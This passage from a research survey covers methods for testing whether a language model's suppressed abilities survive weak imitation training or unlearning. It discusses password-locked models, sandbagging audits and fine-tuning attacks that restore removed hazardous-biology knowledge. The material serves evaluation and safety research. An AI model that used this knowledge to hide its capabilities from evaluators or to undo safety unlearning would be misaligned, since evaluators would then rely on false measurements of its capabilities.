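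Some evidence suggests that rewards can extend a model's range on tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information, using questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 test questions, the trained model solved five that the original had missed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. This difference is too small to be conclusive, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Some of the five may also have been within the original model's range, since a model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of missing it in all 64 attempts.

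Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what a model knows beforehand. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained with rewards on an arithmetic puzzle reused parts of solutions in structures they had not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that training with rewards helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains, but only if its supervised training had included two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills.

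Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, links these results to whether a model produces correct answers that training can reward. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits: rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average of 47.6%. According to its logs, Gemma-3-1B had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before this training. If it solved each of the six only once, about 0.005% of its attempts were correct.

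Reinforcement learning improved the other two models after they were trained on a hundred worked examples of combined operations. The examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 4.6% to 31.1%. As with the mediocre demonstrations for password-locked models, a little supervised training produced the first correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

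The choice of training problems may also explain some of the disagreement. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it forget easier material. An overall score can therefore hide the gain.

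### What a successful recovery proves

On this evidence, a quick recovery through rewards is good evidence that much of the ability survived. The scores themselves convey little information. If 1% of answers are correct, each score carries on average

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

so the 640 scores in one round carry about 52 bits. That is very little with which to teach a method for solving competition problems. Over many rounds, however, the model can search for new methods and keep the ones that work, so a slow recovery is more ambiguous.

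Even a quick recovery doesn't prove that the whole ability survived. Weak imitation training might destroy the connection between two skills but leave both skills intact, and rewards could then rebuild the connection from rare successes, as they did in Gemma. An improvement that comes mostly from formatting is even weaker evidence. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves behaviour by changing the final output distribution rather than a model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. If that holds more widely, rewards should be better at undoing a superficial change than at repairing a damaged computation.

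### What a failed recovery shows

Qu also trained models on only one of the two operations. They scored zero on the combined problems before and after reinforcement learning, as did the two models that had mastered both. A failure of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks a skill or has the skills but never manages to combine them. The models locked to a random weak source show that reinforcement learning can also fail to recover an entire ability that a password would bring out.

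A failed recovery shows that rewards were not enough with that algorithm, starting point and number of samples. This helps a developer who worries that later reinforcement learning might restore the capability by accident, but a few demonstrations might still restore it immediately.

The training logs can help explain a failure. If none of 32,000 independent answers is correct, the success rate is probably below about 0.01%, but we can't conclude anything more from the rewards. The next step would be to fine-tune the model on a few mediocre solutions, or give it easier problems, until it sometimes succeeds. If it then produces many correct answers but still doesn't improve on new problems, that is stronger evidence that the capability is really lost. It still isn't conclusive, because the off-model students also produced correct answers but needed a different kind of training to recover.

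## How survival is measured

When demonstrations or rewards raise the score of a model trained to imitate weaker behaviour, the gain can come from an ability that survived the training or from new learning. To find out which, experimenters have to use the same elicitation on other models whose history they know. They also have to settle part of the design before the weak imitation training begins.

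### The order of the steps

The strong ceiling is the score that the original model reaches with good elicitation. Experimenters should set it before they train on weak targets, because anyone who has already seen how much performance the trained model recovers could choose a ceiling that makes the recovery look complete. The original model should get every form of elicitation that the trained model will get later, including fine-tuning on good answers. Otherwise, the trained model could gain from elicitation that the original never had.

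The problems also need to be divided into separate sets for weak imitation training, elicitation, choosing settings such as the learning rate, and final scoring, because a model that has seen a test problem during elicitation can repeat the solution.

After training a model to imitate a weak source, the experimenters check on held-out problems that its answers match the source's. Equal scores aren't enough to show this. The share of identical wrong answers is a better sign of copying on maths problems with free-form answers, because two models seldom make the same mistake on them by chance. If the model still scores above the weak source, the experimenters should measure any later gain from that higher score.

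Experimenters then try to elicit the capability with methods that supply progressively more information. They start with a plain request to do well, then try solved examples in the prompt, a prefill (an opening that the experimenter writes for the model's answer), repeated sampling, edits to the activations, and finally fine-tuning on growing numbers of good answers. If performance recovers early in this sequence, the result is easier to interpret, because a request to try hard can't teach the model algebra.

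However, a test that stops before retraining the model can mistake a hidden capability for a lost one. On password-locked models, Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best, solved examples and prefills worked moderately well, and steering the activations was ineffective. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a starker contrast for erased knowledge. Unlearning cut a model's score from 78.9 to 0. Several recovery methods that involved no retraining failed to restore it, but retraining brought it back to 78.2.

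For fine-tuning, the experimenters train separate copies of the weakly trained model on, say, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 good answers and plot each copy's score against the number of answers. They do the same for a control model that never had the capability. If the weakly trained model reaches 50% after 16 answers and the control needs 1,024, the weakly trained model needed 1/64 as much data. The two curves may meet once there is enough data, as they did in Jain and colleagues' experiment with plot twists. It is also useful to plot scores against computing power, because training on a single answer can involve hundreds of passes over it.

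The shape of the curve gives a further clue. Donoway and colleagues use a toy model in which a task has several separate parts and each example shows one of them at random. With 20 parts, a learner needs on average

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72

examples to see every part at least once. Learning speeds up as the examples come close to covering all the parts, and then levels off. A model that already knows the parts can reach its best score much sooner. Real solutions usually show several parts at once, so the number 72 is only an illustration, but a model that regains a complicated skill from five examples probably didn't learn it from them.

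The horizontal axis can also show the number of weights that elicitation may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that the recovered share of the gap grows with that number along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The paper suggests this relationship as a possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

### When elicitation teaches

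According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), further training can make behaviours that a model can already reach more likely, or it can expand the set of behaviours the model can reach. The final score combines both effects.

A never-capable control estimates how much the elicitation taught. It should start from the same weak score and train on the same examples with the same settings. Suppose that the weak score is 20% and the strong score is 60%. After training on the same correct solutions, the tested model reaches 50% and the control reaches 35%. The recovered fractions are

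tested model: (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75

control: (35 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.375

The same solutions produced half as large a gain in a model that had nothing to recover, so only the difference of 0.375, or 15 percentage points of accuracy, is evidence that the ability survived. Using the first figure alone would overstate survival at three quarters of the ability.

The subtraction assumes that the tested model learned as much from the solutions as the control did. A model that regains most of its ability from the first few solutions has less left to learn from the rest, so the difference may understate what survived. The difference is also less certain than either score. With each model tested on a separate sample of 200 problems, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the 95% interval for the difference in fractions runs from about 0.14 to 0.61.

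Good controls are hard to find because the weak source, though often available, is usually a smaller model, and smaller models may learn less from the same data. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 substantially improved the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse. This suggests that 29 solutions are too few to teach the skill from scratch, but a 32-billion-parameter model that lacked the skill might have learned more from them than the smaller models did.

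A better control is a model of the same size and design that was never trained on the relevant material, like Lee and colleagues' model without Korean or O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Such a model rarely exists for a general skill like mathematics. In that case, experimenters can use several imperfect controls, such as the weak source and an early checkpoint of the strong model, and report the result for each.

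A tested model can recover more slowly than its control. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators on 20 examples of a kind of image they had unlearned, and compared them with control models trained from the start without such images. Every unlearned generator recovered more than the control on photographs of faces, but less on handwritten digits. Recovering less than the control is not evidence that the ability survived, but it doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because the earlier training may have made the model harder to retrain.

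### Retraining on unrelated facts

For factual knowledge, experimenters can avoid most new learning by retraining on facts unrelated to the test, as Zheng and colleagues did with invented people. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used this approach to give one of the clearest early demonstrations that suppressed knowledge often remains in the weights. It defines removal strictly. If a model knows that an organisation began in 1948, successful removal should leave the weights no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been if the true year had been 1949.

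Nobody can check directly whether information remains in a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had tried to remove and tested the models on the rest. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man appeared in 1980, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

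Each test used 628 questions for retraining and 157 others for the score. Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One raised the loss on the facts, another disrupted the model's activations, and the third trained the model on wrong answers, which is the closest to weak imitation training. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

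For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods when the unlearning did little harm to other knowledge. Training on wrong answers initially lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did.

The recovery rate differs from the recovered fraction because it doesn't subtract the score a model would get by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned one recovers to 70.4%. The recovery rate is 70.4/80, or 88%, but the recovered fraction, which subtracts 25 points from both scores, is 45.4/55, or about 83%. A model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 31%.

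The results were very different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After training on wrong birth years, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing could produce. The method that raises the loss gave the same result. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to undo than knowledge from pretraining. An experiment that teaches a strong behaviour by fine-tuning and then trains it away may therefore exaggerate how easily weak targets would erase an ability learned in pretraining.

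The birthday result also depended on whether the names in the data were unique. In an earlier version of the experiment, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names, and most of the recovery disappeared.

One control was a model that had never learned the birthdays. Training it on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to at most 31.2%, so the facts were almost independent. The positive control was a model that certainly still had the hidden information. It learned birthdays through changes to only the first half of its layers, and some of them were then suppressed through changes to only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the rest.

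Retraining on other facts works by undoing suppression that the facts share. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if the model hides each fact in a separate place, so a low score after retraining doesn't guarantee that the facts are gone. The method also doesn't suit skills such as coding. Testing those still requires a control model that never had the skill. As a positive control, experimenters could use a password-locked copy trained on the same weak targets.

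### Tampering as an upper estimate

Prompts can only put a lower bound on what a model can do. Changing the model's weights or activations can help estimate the upper end. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to forget hazardous biology. They tried five kinds of prompt attack on each version, and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, pruning and edits to the activations.

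The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If fine-tuning barely raises a model's score, undiscovered prompts are unlikely to raise it much further. This inference is based on one original model, and the exceptions show that the score after fine-tuning isn't a strict upper bound on what prompts can achieve.

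The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and three of the altered ones.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Activations pushed towards a random direction | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Training meant to resist tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After circuit-breaking, prompts recovered only 2 points, while tampering recovered 40. The method in the last row resisted recovery best, but the resulting model could hardly hold a conversation. It scored about 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

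All the fine-tuning runs used at most 128 examples and 16 updates. A single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. So little training is unlikely to teach much biology, but some runs used biology papers, so new learning may have contributed to the gains. Counting new learning as surviving knowledge is acceptable in a safety assessment, because it makes the estimate more cautious, but it is an error when measuring survival. Experimenters therefore still need a control that never had the knowledge.

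Trying more attacks doesn't always add much evidence. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. Similar attacks may therefore fail for the same reason, so trying a different kind of attack is more informative than trying another variant of one that has failed.

### False positives in honest models

Fine-tuning can recover an ability without showing why the model's score was low. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was enough to recover the hidden abilities of the models Cedar and Oak. But it also raised the score of Baobab, a model that wasn't hiding anything, by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. The investigators wrongly concluded that Baobab was underperforming on that test.

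Keeping the version of each model with the largest gain, as they did, favours false positives. Even without that choice, honest models may improve when shown how to approach a test. To interpret a gain, investigators need to know how much honest models gain from the same procedure. If honest models gain 0 to 10 points, a 10-point rise could be ordinary improvement, but a 30-point rise would be hard to explain without a suppressed ability.

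The original model is the baseline for weak imitation training, as long as nobody has already changed its behaviour. If one demonstration raises the original model's score from 60% to 68%, a similar rise when the trained model is given the same demonstration is not evidence that the training hid anything.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

Sample-efficiency curves, which plot score against the number of good answers used in training, measure survival most directly, because whether a capability survived is a question of how much effort it takes to recover. The curves show how much less data the tested model needs than the control to reach the same score, but not whether the whole old method survived or only useful pieces of it.

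Best-of-N sampling involves no training, so it can't teach the model anything. It can show that correct answers are still within the model's reach, as it did for many problems in the experiments on off-model training. However, it needs questions with answers that are hard to guess. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer with probability

1 − (3/4)^16 ≈ 0.99

so a model with no knowledge would look almost perfect. Even on open questions, the weak source may solve many more problems in 16 attempts than in one. Its best-of-16 score is therefore the right baseline, and only success well beyond it suggests that the strong behaviour remains. A tester who checks the answers also has to pick out the correct one, which the model may be unable to do.

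A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about the right answer, but not that the model can use it. Training the same probe on activations from the control model that never had the capability shows how much of the score comes from the probe's own training. A failed probe is weak evidence that the capability was lost. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models with disrupted activations, even though prompts can still extract knowledge from those models.

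If a fixed edit to the activations restores correct answers across many new problems, the rest of the model's computation can still produce them. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model itself gives the answers. After weak imitation training, the difficulty is finding the edit without a password. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided using the password when they looked for attention heads to adjust. They compared the locked model's ordinary answers with its answers after a prefill, which had already recovered part of the ability. The same comparison could work on a model trained to imitate weaker behaviour, but only if a prefill brings back some strong answers.

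Recovery in a domain that the training examples didn't cover is good evidence that the training removed a general suppression. The evidence is stronger when the two domains have little in common. *BLUR* (2025) found that even loosely related data could bring back some unlearned knowledge, but that more overlap with the erased material brought greater recovery. Experimenters can therefore vary the overlap and see whether a model still recovers when the examples can teach it little about the tested domain. Improvement in an untrained domain isn't conclusive without a control, because honest models also improve this way. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, one programming demonstration raised an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as a demonstration from the set itself.

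### Errors that change the result

A low ceiling can inflate the recovered fraction, as Che and colleagues' results show. Their original model scored 70% without an attack and 75% with the best prompt attack. For the circuit-broken model, the recovered fraction is (66 − 26)/(70 − 26), or 0.91, if the ceiling is 70%, and (66 − 26)/(75 − 26), or 0.82, if it is 75%. A fraction above 1 usually means that the ceiling was too low or that elicitation taught the model something new.

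Choosing the best checkpoint on the final test also inflates the score. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of three independent scores is on average about 4 points too high. Checkpoints from one run are similar to each other, so the inflation is usually smaller. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the length of training this way, but reduced the inflation by first averaging over three runs.

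Deeb and Roger searched six learning rates and six stopping points per run, and used the test questions to choose the best. This may explain why their control reached 31.2% when guessing would give 25%. A score over two rounds of 157 questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the best of 36 independent results would be about 5 points above 25% by luck. Experimenters can avoid this inflation by choosing the checkpoint on separate questions. If they can't, they should at least give the control the same search, so that both scores are inflated.

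Format errors can look like lost ability. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems before weak imitation training and 40% after it, but the trained model puts only half of its correct answers where the scoring program can read them. Its measured score is 20%, which happens to match the weak source. One demonstration of the correct format raises the score to 40%, so the recovered fraction is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.5. The demonstration did not change the model's ability to solve the problems, and half of the gap had persisted in its behaviour throughout.

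Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer tokens, or first converting all answers to a standard form, so that the curve doesn't reflect the model learning the answer format. It also helps to report how many answers the scoring program could parse, and to have a person or a more flexible program check the rest.

Too few repetitions can make a chance result look like a finding. Suppose that three elicitation runs use different random seeds, which set choices such as the order of examples, and score 42%, 50% and 58%. The average is 50%, but with only three runs the 95% interval is about 30% to 70%, which includes both the control's 35% and the original 60%. Two runs of weak imitation training on the same data may also suppress an ability to different degrees, and repeating only the elicitation misses this variation. At least some repetitions should therefore start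 from the original model.

### Patterns of results

The interpretations below assume that the ceiling is valid, that the weakly trained model and the control start from the same score, and that the differences are larger than the variation between runs.

| Result | Reading | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores above its weak targets before any elicitation | Behaviour persistence | Longer training on weak targets might remove it |
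| A prompt that gives away no solutions restores the strong score | The capability survived and is still available through prompts | The weak score may have reflected the answer format |
| A few good answers restore most of the strong score, and the control barely improves | Strong evidence of capability persistence | The control may be worse at learning in general |
| The tested model reaches 50% and the control 35% | Part of the gain is evidence of survival; the rest could be new learning | The split depends on the control and the amount of data |
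| Both models improve at the same rate | No evidence of survival | The task may be too easy to teach, which would hide a difference |
| The tested model improves more slowly than the control | No evidence of survival; possible damage or resistance to retraining | A different method might still recover the ability |
| Retraining on some facts restores others that nobody could infer from them | The other facts were still in the weights | The facts may overlap in ways the experimenters missed |
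| A probe finds the right answers, but no elicitation method does | Relevant information remains; the ability to use it is unproven | The probe may have learned part of the task |
| Every method fails, but the same methods restore a positive control | Evidence that the ability is lost or much harder to reach | The positive control may have been easier to unlock |
| Every method fails on the positive control too | No conclusion, because the methods are too weak | Stronger elicitation might give a different result |
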